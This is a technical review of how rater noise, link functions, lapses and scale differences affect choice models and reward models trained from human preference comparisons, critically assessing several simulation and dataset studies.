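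A model with identical coefficients for both kinds of choice fit poorly, with a statistic of 22.8, above the threshold of 12.6. Allowing the scale to differ between the two kinds reduced the statistic to 6.4, below the threshold of 11.1. The estimated scale for the worst choices was 0.37 times that for the other kind, so their noise scale was about 2.7 times as large.

If that is right, changing the question from "which is best" to "which is worst" nearly tripled the noise. But the separate fits cast some doubt on this, because the most popular reason had a coefficient of 0.69 in the best choices and −0.16 in the worst choices, and a positive ratio of scales cannot change a coefficient's sign. With so few respondents, the test may have missed a real difference in how people approached the two questions.

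### Task complexity and fatigue

*Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Feit, 2009) summarizes earlier work in which the noise scale rose with the complexity of the choice and was larger for choices about future consumption than about immediate consumption. Feit argues that errors in the statistical model could hardly be the whole explanation, because the noise scale changed with the task.

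Analysts can check for fatigue by using early and late choices as the two datasets in the test. Bradley and Daly found in 1994 that choices became noisier as a survey went on, but in *Not Bored Yet* (2012), Hess, Hensher and Daly found no clear trend across several datasets. Practice may offset fatigue, at least in surveys of ordinary length.

### Noise that varies from person to person

The generalized multinomial logit model lets every person have their own noise scale as well as their own tastes. In one version,

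a person's coefficients = c × (average weights + personal deviations),

where c is the person's consistency, or one over the noise scale. If c is the same for everyone, the model reduces to the standard "mixed logit", in which only tastes vary. If the deviations are all zero, people differ only in how noisy they are. Fiebig and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, compared the models on ten datasets, using two measures of fit that penalize extra parameters. Models with varying noise did better than the mixed logit on both measures in all ten. They can describe people who decide almost entirely on one attribute as well as people whose choices look nearly random. According to Feit, an earlier version of this research suggested that varying noise matters most when the options are complex.

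Feit then asked which people were noisier, using a survey in which 201 respondents decided whether to buy each of 20 hypothetical computers. Self-rated experts chose more consistently, with each unit on the expertise variable lowering the noise scale by about 25% (95% interval 6% to 41%). Older respondents and people who already owned a computer were noisier. But when Feit assumed that everyone had the same tastes, the estimated effect of expertise shrank to 7%, with an interval that included zero. In a second survey, of students choosing bathroom scales, Feit found no link between noise and having recently bought one.

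Feit's paper is an unpublished draft, and its simulations suggest that it may overstate how much the noise scale differs between people. In simulated data where the logarithm of the noise scale had a true variance of 0.1, the model overestimated that variance by 0.23 with 20 choices per person, the same number as in the computer survey. The error fell to 0.05 with 50 choices and 0.02 with 100, and Feit could not fit the model with 10. The direction of the expertise effect is probably more trustworthy than its size.

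### Separating noise from taste

Hess and Rose raised a more fundamental objection in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?* (2012). As Davis and colleagues summarize it, the generalized model allows people to differ in both noise and preference, but the differences it attributes to noise may be indistinguishable from differences in preference. Someone who cares half as much as usual about every listed attribute will make the same choices, on average, as someone with typical preferences and twice the usual noise.

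With a single attribute the two explanations are always equivalent, as Feit points out. With several attributes, noise has a recognizable effect, because it raises or lowers all of a person's coefficients in the same proportion. If tastes and noise are independent, the covariance between the coefficients on attributes j and k is

E(1/s²) × cov(wⱼ, wₖ) + var(1/s) × mean(wⱼ) × mean(wₖ),

where w is a person's weight on an attribute and s is their noise scale. The second term exists only if noise varies. Feit simulated people whose weights on different attributes were unrelated and added modest differences in noise. The coefficients on any two attributes with nonzero average weights then had correlations of between 0.5 and 0.9 in size.

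But correlated tastes could produce the same correlations. Feit notes that a mixed logit with unrestricted correlations can reproduce this pattern, though not the skewed distributions that come with it. In another simulation, 600 people with varying tastes and noise made 50 choices each. A simple mixed logit without noise differences described the population better than the generalized model on all three measures used. Feit ran this simulation only once and cautions that a repetition might come out differently. Still, it weakens the most natural reading of the ten-dataset result. The better fit shows that people's coefficients tend to rise and fall together, but not whether noise is the cause.

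### When the choice of unit changes the conclusion

Davis and colleagues show how the confusion can mislead an analyst who follows the standard test correctly. They simulated two groups of 5,000 people, each of whom chose once among three options with four attributes. The last column gives the coefficients, in units of group B's noise, from a joint model that assumes the two groups share the same preferences.

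| | True weight, A | True weight, B | Fitted alone, A | Fitted alone, B | Joint model, B's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Attribute 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Attribute 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Attribute 4 | −2 | −1 | −0.41 | −0.13 | −0.13 |

Group B does not care about the first two attributes. Yet the test statistic is 0.02, below the threshold of 7.81, so the test gives no reason to reject shared preferences. When the coefficients are expressed in units of group A's noise, all four are statistically significant, and an analyst would report that both groups care about all four attributes but B is less consistent. In units of B's noise, only the last two are significant. The two versions have the same likelihood and predict the same choices.

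The joint model also estimates that B's noise scale is 3.2 times A's, although the simulation set it at 1.8 times. B's members put half as much weight on attributes 3 and 4 as A's members did, and the model treated that difference in taste as additional noise.

An extreme case comes from a real survey of 318 people about ways to offset damage to marine wildlife. Davis and colleagues compared 68 respondents who seemed to have chosen at random with the other 250. The test did not reject shared preferences in this case either (the statistic was 8.34, below the critical value of 9.49), provided that the random group's noise scale was more than 40 million times as large as the other group's. With the units reversed, the estimated ratio was only about 73,000, at the same log-likelihood. Any huge ratio fits about equally well, because random choices are compatible with every possible set of preferences.

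The Chilean fishers show the problem in a less artificial setting. Davis and colleagues fitted a model that divided them into a consistent group, with a quarter of the fishers, and a noisier group with the rest. Three reasons differed significantly from the baseline in units based on the consistent group's choices of the best reason. Only one did in units based on the noisier group's choices of the best reason, and none did in units based on that group's choices of the worst. A reader who saw only the first result would attribute preferences to all the fishers that the data clearly support for only about 13 of them.

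Converting coefficients from one group's units to another's can change their statistical significance, because the ratio of the groups' noise scales is itself an estimate. If the ratio were known exactly, the conversion would multiply each coefficient and its standard error by the same number, and significance would not change. Davis and colleagues demonstrate this with two simulated datasets that had nearly the same ratio, estimated slightly more precisely in one than in the other. After rescaling, all four coefficients stayed significant in the dataset with the more precise estimate, and none did in the other. They recommend reporting the coefficients in every group's units. The same practice would suit a reward model with a separate noise scale for each group of raters, where reward differences in the experts' units can look well established even if the other raters' labels barely support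 them.

### Why willingness to pay escapes the problem

Economists can often avoid the unit by dividing one coefficient by another. Suppose a buyer gives longer battery life a weight of 2 and each extra $100 in price a weight of −0.5. With a noise scale of 1, the coefficients equal these weights, and the buyer would pay 2 / 0.5 = 4 times $100, or $400, for the longer battery life. With a noise scale of 2, the coefficients fall to 1 and −0.25, but the ratio still gives $400. Feit describes a model by Sonnier, Ainslie and Otter (2007) that estimates willingness to pay directly. It predicted held-out choices among cars and cameras better than the standard mixed logit did.

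Dividing a coefficient by the price coefficient cancels the noise only if the noise affects both equally. Pooling people with different noise scales still gives more influence to those who choose more consistently. The ratio also becomes unstable when the price coefficient is close to zero.

A reward model could use the same method if its comparisons included something with a stable value to the rater, such as waiting time. In the earlier example, the formatting and drug-interaction prompts had true gaps of 1 and 3, but noise scales of 0.5 and 3 turned these into learned gaps of 2 and 1. If the developer sometimes delays the better answer, and raters dislike each minute of delay by 0.5, the learned penalty per minute is 1 on the formatting prompt and 0.17 on the drug-interaction prompt. Dividing each learned gap by its penalty per minute gives 2 minutes and 6 minutes, which restores the true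 ratio of 1 to 3.

The developer could do this without assuming a link, by increasing the better answer's delay until raters split evenly. The remaining gap must then be zero, whether the noise is logistic, normal or Cauchy, so the method avoids both the arbitrary unit and the uncertain tails.

But this method works only if the developer varies the delay independently of answer quality, the raters experience the delay, and they mind a minute's wait equally on every prompt. Answer length is a poor substitute for delay, because raters may welcome extra detail on one prompt and resent it on another. On expert subjects, the trade-off may also measure the rater's confidence as well as the value of the answer. For example, a rater who knows that they are bad at judging drug interactions may refuse to wait six minutes for the answer that looks better to them.

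### Lapses flatten the whole curve

Lapses are a familiar problem in psychology. Wichmann and Hill, in *The Psychometric Function* (2001), studied curves that relate the strength of a stimulus to the share of correct responses. They showed that even a few lapses can seriously bias the estimated slope if the analyst assumes there are none. They recommend estimating the lapse rate along with the rest of the curve, while restricting it to small values.

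The bias matters for reward models because a lapse on an easy pair can distort the estimated gaps between close answers. Suppose raters follow a logistic curve with a slope of 1 but choose at random 4% of the time, which limits agreement to 98%. An analyst fits a logistic curve that ignores lapses to equal numbers of labels at several known gaps.

| Gaps in the data | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 0.89 |
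| 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 6 | 0.82 |
| 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 | 0.72 |

Each added pair is easier than the last but makes the estimate worse. On the lapse-free curve, a rater should almost never choose the worse option at a gap of 10, so fitting such a choice flattens the whole curve. With all six pairs, the fitted curve predicts 67% agreement at a gap of 1, where the raters agree 72% of the time. If a reward model could fit every pair separately, errors on easy pairs would not distort its predictions for the others, but real reward models share their weights across pairs.

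The analyst would also overestimate the raters' noise scale by about 40%. A rater who is careful but sometimes distracted can therefore look like one who is mildly unsure about everything, and some of the noise differences economists report may be differences in attention. The analyst should keep the easy pairs in the data and include a lapse rate in the model.

### From lists of attributes to long answers

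None of these experiments asked people to compare long texts. The links should still be hard to tell apart for such texts, because the difficulty comes from how similar their curves are, not from the material. The problem is probably worse for language-model data, where most pairs have only one label. Raters of long texts very likely differ in consistency too, and lapses seem unavoidable in any long labeling job. But there is little basis for applying the experiments' numbers to long texts, such as a 25% reduction in noise for self-rated experts.

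The effect of length is harder to predict. Longer answers take more effort to read, which the work on complexity suggests would make choices noisier, but they also give an attentive rater more chances to find a decisive mistake. To find out, a developer could have the same raters compare short and long versions of the same answers, then apply Swait and Louviere's test to the labels.

Expertise may also affect consumer choices and ratings of factual answers differently. Someone buying a computer is the authority on their own taste, so it is reasonable to model an expert buyer as a less noisy one. But a novice rating factual answers may consistently prefer a confident mistake to a hedged correct answer. No positive noise scale can represent this preference, because changing the scale doesn't change which answer the rater is more likely to choose.

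Choice experiments also have the advantage that the researcher wrote the list of attributes, whereas nobody has a complete list of what raters notice in a page of prose. Feit warns that people who care about something missing from the model will look noisy, and that this can happen even in a controlled survey. If a reward model fails to represent tone, for example, raters who care about tone will seem inconsistent however carefully they choose.

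Raters' lapses may not be random on long texts. A rater who skims will tend to notice a bad opening but miss mistakes in the middle of an answer, so the error rate would depend on where the flaw is. Developers could measure this by planting the same obvious error at different points in answers of different lengths and checking how often raters choose the flawed version.

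## Simulations in which the true reward is known

In choice experiments, nobody knows what the participants really valued. Asking them doesn't settle the matter, because their answers, like their choices, may be biased. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) added in *Human irrationality* that experimenters can't assign someone a particular bias.

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true reward, generates labels from it with one kind of noise, fits a model that may assume another kind, and scores the result with the true reward. If only the noise changes between two runs, any systematic difference in the results is due to the noise.

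### Early work on wrong models of people

Chan and colleagues simulated demonstrations instead of comparisons. Simulated people acted in a small artificial world, and a learner inferred the reward from their actions. Each person departed from perfect rationality in one of eight ways, such as random error, short-sightedness or an inflated sense of control over chance events. A learner that mistook a systematic bias for random error could do worse than one that ignored the actions and kept its prior beliefs. Modeling the right type of bias worked better than assuming random error, even when the modeled strength was only roughly right.

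The study also found that imperfect people can be more informative than perfect ones if the learner models them correctly. In 20 randomly generated worlds, seven of the eight departures from perfect behavior improved the learner's inferences at some strength. The result for random error fits what happens with comparisons, where raters who never erred would give no information about how much better one option is than another.

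Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a small error in the assumed model of a person can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, in every situation and under every possible reward, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This person's behavior differs from the model only in tiny intervals around the actions that the learner observed.

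Such a coincidence is unlikely in practice, and their second theorem gives conditions under which small model errors stay small.

- **Curvature.** As a function of the reward parameters, the log-probability of every action must curve downward at least as sharply as a parabola with some fixed curvature c. This must hold for both the real behavior and the assumed model.
- **Identification.** The data must determine a unique reward.
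- **Averaging.** The guarantee covers the average error over many possible datasets, not the error in the unluckiest one.

The average squared error in the reward parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the real behavior and the assumed model.

For a single Bradley–Terry comparison, the curvature equals the Fisher information of one label, so c is the smallest Fisher information over the gaps that the developer allows. The multiplier 2/c is 8 if all gaps are near zero and 113 if gaps can reach 4, so the theorem guarantees much less about lopsided comparisons than about close ones. If the model's predicted agreement rate is wrong by 1.2 percentage points, the learned gap is off by 0.05 when the answers are evenly matched, but by 0.52 when the true gap is 4 and the raters agree less often than predicted.

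Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They simulated several biases and also trained a model to imitate ten real players. In all these tests, the reward error shrank as the assumed model approached the demonstrator's actual behavior, and the worst case did not occur.

### Bending the link on purpose

Kallus applied the same approach to comparisons, changing only the link. In the first experiment, each prompt is a list of 20 random numbers, and there are ten possible answers, all equally likely under the starting policy. A small neural network with random weights defines the true reward. Simulated raters then label 1,000 pairs of answers using the link

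P(1 beats 2) = ½σ(4(gap − s)) + ½σ(4(gap + s)).

This describes raters who lean by an amount s toward one of the two answers, chosen at random with equal chance on each comparison. With s = 0 the link is logistic. As s grows, the link flattens in the middle, where raters are close to guessing. The table shows agreement rates at the two ends of the range Kallus tested. The last column gives the gap someone would infer from the shifted raters' direct comparisons by assuming s = 0.

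| True gap | Agreement, s = 0 | Agreement, s = 1.5 | Inferred gap, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 56.0% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 94.0% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 1.67 |

The inferred gaps are too small, and they are also out of proportion. The inferred value for a true gap of 2 is more than eleven times the value for a true gap of 1, when it should be twice as large, so changing the unit cannot correct them.

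The experiment compared DPO, which assumes a logistic link, with three methods that Kallus designed for an unknown link. Profiled SPO (PSPO) alternates between training the policy and fitting an increasing curve to the labels. Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) estimates the link at each gap by averaging the labels of pairs with similar gaps. Ranking SPO (RSPO) compares pairs with other pairs, so its exact form uses only the order of the gaps. Because that form is hard to train, the experiment used a version with a logistic loss instead.

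After training, Kallus rescaled each policy to a KL budget of 0.2 and scored it with the true reward. Kallus repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

| Method | Reward as s grows from 0 to 1.5 |
|---|---|
| DPO | Good at first, then deteriorates |
| RSPO | Somewhat robust to small shifts, then deteriorates |
| PSPO | Roughly flat, but held back by difficult optimization |
| OSPO | Best at every shift |

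The test is fair because the policies share a KL budget, so an error in the unit of reward doesn't affect the rescaled policy. However, the flat stretch in the link removes information as well as creating a mismatch. At a gap of zero, the slope falls from 1 at s = 0 to about 0.01 at s = 1.5. Kallus attributes the slight decline of PSPO to this loss of information. But PSPO and OSPO largely kept their performance with labels as uninformative as DPO's, so most of the extra damage to DPO probably came from assuming the wrong curve.

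### The same test with a small language model

Kallus repeated the test with Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that had been lightly trained on example answers. The model wrote two answers to each of 5,000 prompts. A larger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, provided the scores that served as the true reward. Kallus rescaled the score differences to a standard deviation of 1 and generated labels from them using a similar family of shifted links. The training methods were given the labels but not the scores.

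The methods performed similarly when the link was logistic. DPO deteriorated as the link moved away from logistic, while PSPO, OSPO and RSPO held up better. This time PSPO and OSPO were noisier than RSPO, even though Kallus had mixed a 5% share of the logistic curve into both to stabilize training.

Kallus asks readers to treat this result qualitatively, and the details justify this. The experiment was repeated four times at a KL budget of 0.5. By default, training took 100 steps on four comparisons each, so the gradient updates used only about 400 of the 5,000 comparisons. The evaluation used 64 prompts from the same set that supplied the training data. The experiment is evidence that the wrong link can hurt a language model under otherwise ideal conditions, but it gives little idea of how much and can't show which of the three alternatives a developer should use.

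### When the direction of a difference is enough

All of these methods require a measure of how much better one answer is than another, whether they assume the link or estimate it. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) introduces a method that requires only the direction of the difference.

1. Make a small random change to the policy's weights.
2. Run the old and new versions, and ask raters which run was better.
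3. If a majority prefers the new version, move the weights in the direction of the change. Otherwise, move them in the opposite direction.

For a small change, the difference in average reward is approximately the slope of the average reward in that direction times the size of the step. The sign of the difference therefore shows which direction increases the average reward. Its size would only help decide how far to move, which the developer can set separately through the learning rate. Any link that rises with the gap and treats the two options symmetrically preserves the sign for a given pair of runs, so the developer doesn't need to know the link to use the method.

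Zhang and Ying tested this on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Some simulated raters had a logistic link and others a linear one, in which the probability of preference rises in a straight line until it reaches 100%. The competing methods that needed a link always assumed the logistic one. They included an online version of DPO, a reward model followed by PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), and ZPG, an earlier method by Zhang and Ying that makes similar random changes but uses the assumed link to estimate the size of each difference. Evolution strategies, which keep whichever version the raters prefer, assume no link. The table gives the average true reward per run after training, over 50 random seeds.

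| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model + PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategies | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

With linear raters, online DPO lost 43% of its reward on HalfCheetah but hardly any on Hopper. ZPG lost 22% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, and Sign-SZPO lost only 3% and 2%. ZPG still learned useful behavior because the wrong link distorts the length of its steps but not their direction. The reward model with PPO failed under both links, so the failure had little to do with the link. Its learned reward kept rising while the robot became worse than before training.

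These figures probably overstate the effect of the mismatch. Evolution strategies, which assume no link, also lost 22% on Hopper. The two groups of raters also differed in more than the shape of their link. With the constants that Zhang and Ying chose, the linear raters' agreement rose a third more slowly on HalfCheetah and a fifth more slowly on Hopper as the gap widened from zero, so they were less reliable on close pairs.

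Sign-SZPO also had 101 simulated raters judge every pair of runs. If each rater has a 60% chance of picking the better run, the majority picks it 98% of the time. A language-model dataset with one label per pair doesn't allow this kind of majority vote.

A more basic limitation is that raters compare individual runs, while the goal is a higher average reward. Zhang and Ying illustrate this with a policy that always earns 1 and a rival that earns 2 with probability q and otherwise gambles, earning 5 a fifth of the time and 0 the rest. The gamble averages 1, so the rival averages 1 + q and is better whenever q is above 0. But raters who always choose the better of two runs will favor the rival only if q exceeds 0.375. For logistic raters with a noise scale of 1, the threshold is 0.277. Raters whose link is linear over the whole range of rewards would always favor the better policy.

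Having more raters compare the same pair of runs makes this problem worse, because a large majority vote behaves like a single rater who never errs. Showing raters batches of runs helps if they can judge the average of a batch. The problem had little effect on the two robots because their simulations involve little chance, so runs of the same policy tend to earn similar rewards.

### Is a correct ranking enough?

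Sun and colleagues also argue that order is sufficient, but they mean the order of answers rather than of policies. They call a reward model "order-consistent" if it ranks answers correctly.

If the reward only has to rank answers correctly, a simpler method than Bradley–Terry is enough. Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, without the competing answer as input. They use the log-odds of winning as the reward.

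Sun and colleagues compared the classifiers with Bradley–Terry in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two main datasets of prompts and several ways of choosing pairs. A published reward model again served as the true reward. The simulated raters had logistic noise at six scales, from 0.1 to 2, so between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. To score each learned reward, they used it to pick the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, then checked that answer's true reward. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the noise increased, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

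The runs are good evidence that a developer who picks the top-scoring answer doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. But they can't test whether ranking is enough for other purposes, because picking the top answer uses only the ranking. The runs also varied the scale of the noise but not its shape, so they don't show what happens when the assumed link is wrong.

The theorem also provides only limited support. It guarantees a nearly correct ranking if the model agrees with nearly all the labels, but no model can reliably predict random errors. When 5% of labels are wrong, the theorem guarantees at best that the model orders about 11% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. In practice, models average out errors across similar answers, which the theorem does not account for.

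An example with three answers shows where the argument fails. Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer (true reward 0) 50% of the time, a good answer (reward 9) 40% of the time and an excellent answer (reward 10) 10% of the time. The table shows the policy that maximizes average reward under a KL budget of 0.5, first for the true reward and then for two learned rewards that rank the answers in the same order.

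| Reward used in training | Bad | Good | Excellent | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 40% | 10% | 4.6 |
| 0, 9, 10 (true) | 5% | 71% | 24% | 8.8 |
| 0, 6, 10 | 10% | 49% | 40% | 8.5 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 25% | 25% | 49% | 7.2 |

Under the true reward, the good answer is nearly as valuable as the excellent one and already common, so the policy uses most of its budget to get rid of the bad answer. Under the last reward, the good answer is almost worthless, so the policy uses its budget to make the rare excellent answer more common and still gives the bad answer a quarter of the time. It achieves only 63% of the possible improvement, even though its reward model ranks the answers correctly. All four policies have the same best answer, and a developer who generated 500 answers and kept the one with the highest reward would get the excellent answer with any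 of the three rewards.

The middle case better represents ordinary errors in the link, and it still achieves 92% of the possible improvement. So Sun and colleagues are right that ranking matters most, but they go too far in concluding that the gaps don't matter. A developer who trains a policy with a KL penalty or KL budget also needs the relative sizes of the gaps to be right.

The gambling example from Zhang and Ying also shows that, when outcomes are uncertain, their order is not enough to determine which policy has the higher average. If the jackpot were worth 3 instead of 5, the outcomes would still rank 0, 1, 2, 3, but the gamble's average would fall from 1 to 0.6. For small q, the rival would then be the worse policy.

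### What simulated raters leave out

In the experiments by Kallus, Zhang and Ying, and Sun and colleagues, all simulated raters share one reward, and within each run the chance of an error depends only on the reward gap between the two answers. Real raters may also skim, or find some prompts harder to judge than others with the same gap. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about noise that varies by prompt or answer, which in theory does damage that a better link function can't undo.

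None of the three tested the most familiar mismatch either, in which the noise is normal but the method assumes it is logistic. Kallus chose a link that can differ sharply from the logistic curve, which makes the effect easier to detect but is little guide to its likely size with real raters. The normal curve is much closer to the logistic one, so the losses from assuming logistic noise would probably be smaller, except where lopsided comparisons matter.

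The simulated learning problem is also easier than the real one. In the first experiment by Kallus, the network that defines the true reward has the same architecture as the policy, which guarantees that the policy can represent the best solution. In the second, the policy and the model that stands in for the true reward both come from the Qwen3 family. A language model may learn the scores of a related model more easily than it learns what people value.

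Results from simulated raters can mislead. Sun and colleagues found that reward models improved when simulated raters compared answers to different prompts, because such answers tend to differ more in quality, which makes the labels more accurate. The improvement was largest when answers to the same prompt were very similar. But a simulated rater can compare a recipe with tax advice as easily as it compares two recipes. A person might find that comparison confusing, and the extra noise could cancel the benefit.

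Researchers could study real human noise in tasks where the true reward is known. Ten people played Lunar Lander for Hong and colleagues, who knew the players' goal because the game set it. Researchers could run a similar experiment on text by planting a known number of factual errors in each answer and paying raters to choose the answer with fewer. The raters would make real mistakes, and the researchers would know which answer was better and by how many errors.

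## Reward models fitted to labels from many raters

Nobody knows the true reward behind real preference data, so researchers check how well a noise model predicts choices outside its training data and whether its rewards help to pick better answers. Several recent studies report gains from richer noise models on these tests. But in most of them the richer model also had extra information about the answers or the raters, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the description of noise.

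### Letting noise differ between answers

A Gaussian reward model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer, as in Thurstone's Case III. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares this model with Bradley–Terry on four datasets with several votes per pair. Small panels of people voted on MultiPref (about 8,000 pairs), HelpSteer2 (9,000) and HelpSteer3 (20,000). In PersonalLLM (40,000 pairs), the votes come from ten existing reward models.

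The richest model in the comparison is a Gaussian model with threshold labels, which mark whether an answer's quality rating exceeds a low and a high threshold. The labels come from an outside scorer, either the Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models acting as a judge. The thresholds are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scorer's ratings.

The table gives accuracy in percent for a base model with one billion parameters. Each cell shows accuracy on RewardBench, whose pairs have an agreed better answer, then on PPE-P, which tests agreement with human preferences between chatbot answers.

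| Training data | Bradley–Terry, vote shares | Bradley–Terry, majority label | Gaussian | Gaussian with Skywork thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7 / 55.6 | 58.6 / 56.2 | 48.1 / 56.8 | 67.0 / 56.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2 / 57.3 | 73.5 / 57.4 | 68.7 / 56.3 | 74.9 / 57.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1 / 59.0 | 64.8 / 59.0 | 65.7 / 58.0 | 71.6 / 60.2 |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3 / 57.5 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 70.6 / 57.8 | 71.7 / 58.8 |

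These results have no error bars. The most striking gain, 22 points on MultiPref, is over a Bradley–Terry model that did worse than guessing. On PPE-P, the threshold model never beats the best of the other three models by more than 1.2 points.

Without threshold labels, the Gaussian model beat Bradley–Terry on RewardBench for only one of the four datasets. It did better with an eight-billion-parameter base model, scoring 78.3% to Bradley–Terry's 72.6% after training on MultiPref and 88.2% to 87.1% after training on HelpSteer2. The paper calls the two models comparable overall and cites a similar finding in Evan Frick's thesis, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences* (2025).

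The paper takes this as a sign that a Gaussian model needs something to fix its unit. But the missing unit can't explain these test results, because it doesn't affect the predicted probabilities and so can't change accuracy or calibration on pairs. It seems more likely that a few votes per pair are not enough to learn which answers are more contested, or that knowing this does little to help predict a typical choice.

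Whether the developer records vote shares or majority labels seems to matter more than the shape of the noise. With the smaller base model, training Bradley–Terry on majority labels instead of vote shares worsened the Brier score on PPE-P from 0.248 to 0.288 for MultiPref and from 0.262 to 0.310 for PersonalLLM. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. Switching from Bradley–Terry to a Gaussian model improved it by only about 0.002 for both datasets. HelpSteer2 was an exception, because the two kinds of label gave the same score and the Gaussian model did worse. All these scores are poor, since always predicting 50% would give 0.25.

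The paper studies disagreement but discards every pair on which the votes split evenly, which removes some of the most contested comparisons. Discarding ties can also distort the rewards. If four raters judge each pair and 60% of people prefer the first answer, that answer's average vote share rises to 65% among pairs without a tie. This increases the reward gap under a logistic model from 0.41 to 0.63.

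### Where the gain from threshold labels comes from

Skywork on its own scores 93.1% on RewardBench and 66.5% on PPE-P, higher than any of the models trained with its threshold labels. The labels therefore contain much information about quality that the votes lack. A developer who only wanted accuracy on these benchmarks would be better off using Skywork directly.

The trained models don't simply copy the judge, though. With the larger base model and MultiPref, labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced a reward model with 83.1% accuracy on RewardBench, slightly above the judge's 81.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a stronger judge, at 86.1%, but its labels produced a worse reward model, at 80.7%. This reversal may only reflect variation between training runs.

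The paper compares the threshold model only with models trained without the threshold labels, so its results can't separate the benefit of learning each answer's dispersion from the benefit of having more information about quality. A fair test would train a model that assumes equal noise for every answer on the same threshold labels. If that model improved just as much, the extra labels would explain the improvement.

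In the paper's simulations, where the threshold labels come from the same noisy values as the votes, the model recovers both the means and the dispersions. The evidence from HelpSteer2 is less clear. The thresholds also weakened a strong correlation between the learned means and dispersions there, but nobody knows the true dispersions, so the weaker correlation doesn't show that the new estimates are right.

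### Picking answers and training a policy

The same paper used reward models trained on MultiPref to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts. Scores from a larger reward model, UltraRM, served as the proxy for true quality. The threshold models picked better answers than the others, and those with Skywork labels did best. Ranking answers by a low quantile of the reward, which penalizes dispersion, improved the picks further.

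The paper then trained a one-billion-parameter policy with PPO on 20,000 prompts. Policies trained against the threshold models stayed stable. For policies trained against the plain Gaussian model and the majority-label Bradley–Terry model, UltraRM scores soon fell, although those two reward models had picked answers about as well as the vote-share model.

Part of this difference may come from the scale of the rewards. Majority labels produce larger reward gaps than vote shares do, so the same KL penalty (a weight of 0.02) restrains the policy less. Unless the training code rescales rewards, the majority-label policy could have failed just because it moved further from its starting point. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would show whether the threshold model's rewards are better for reasons other than scale.

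Grading with UltraRM is also questionable here, because AI scorers produced both the threshold labels and the final grades. The threshold labels helped much less on PPE-P, where people made the choices.

### Who chooses consistently

Liu and colleagues applied their scale model, in which a rater's consistency depends on personal characteristics, to the PRISM dataset. For PRISM, 1,500 people in 75 countries talked to several language models and scored the answers. Liu and colleagues kept only the first exchange of each conversation and treated the higher-scored answer as the winner, which gave 42,306 pairs with one rater per pair.

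The model estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers consistency relative to a baseline group. Fixing one feature's weight at 1 sets the unit.

| Characteristic | Effect on consistency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Age 35–44 | 0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
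| Unsure whether they have used a language model | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

The intervals look too narrow. Under the model, a label on a pair with reward gap g can add at most g²/4 to the precision of one of these effects. If all 42,306 pairs came from a single age group and had a gap of 1.5, about the larger of the paper's two example gaps, the interval would still be about ±0.013. The paper reports roughly ±0.005 for people aged 35 to 44, who supplied only some of the labels. The calculation also treats labels as independent, although the average person supplied 28 pairs, and someone who scores four answers creates six pairs from four judgments.

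It is also uncertain what the effects mean. Liu and colleagues treat a rater's characteristics as independent of the prompts and answers, but people in PRISM wrote their own prompts. If older participants asked more clear-cut questions, they would look more consistent without being more careful. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that the same person may be reliable on some prompts and much less so on others, which a single consistency value can't represent. The PRISM results also lack the most useful comparison, between how well the model predicts new choices with and without the consistency term.

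### Uncertainty about the reward itself

Liu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for reward gaps and used them to compare two language models, Zephyr and Dolly, on 805 prompts. They declared a tie whenever the interval contained zero. Zephyr's win rate, with each tie counting as half a win, was 50.4%, so it won only six more comparisons than it lost.

In one example, a request for a Bloody Mary recipe, the fitted reward was 1.55 higher for Zephyr's answer than for Dolly's, with an interval from 0.38 to 2.71. Zephyr's answer gave a recipe for a different drink, with tequila in place of vodka, though Dolly's continued into unrelated messages. The interval describes how precisely the labels determine the fitted reward, but doesn't account for anything the reward model leaves out.

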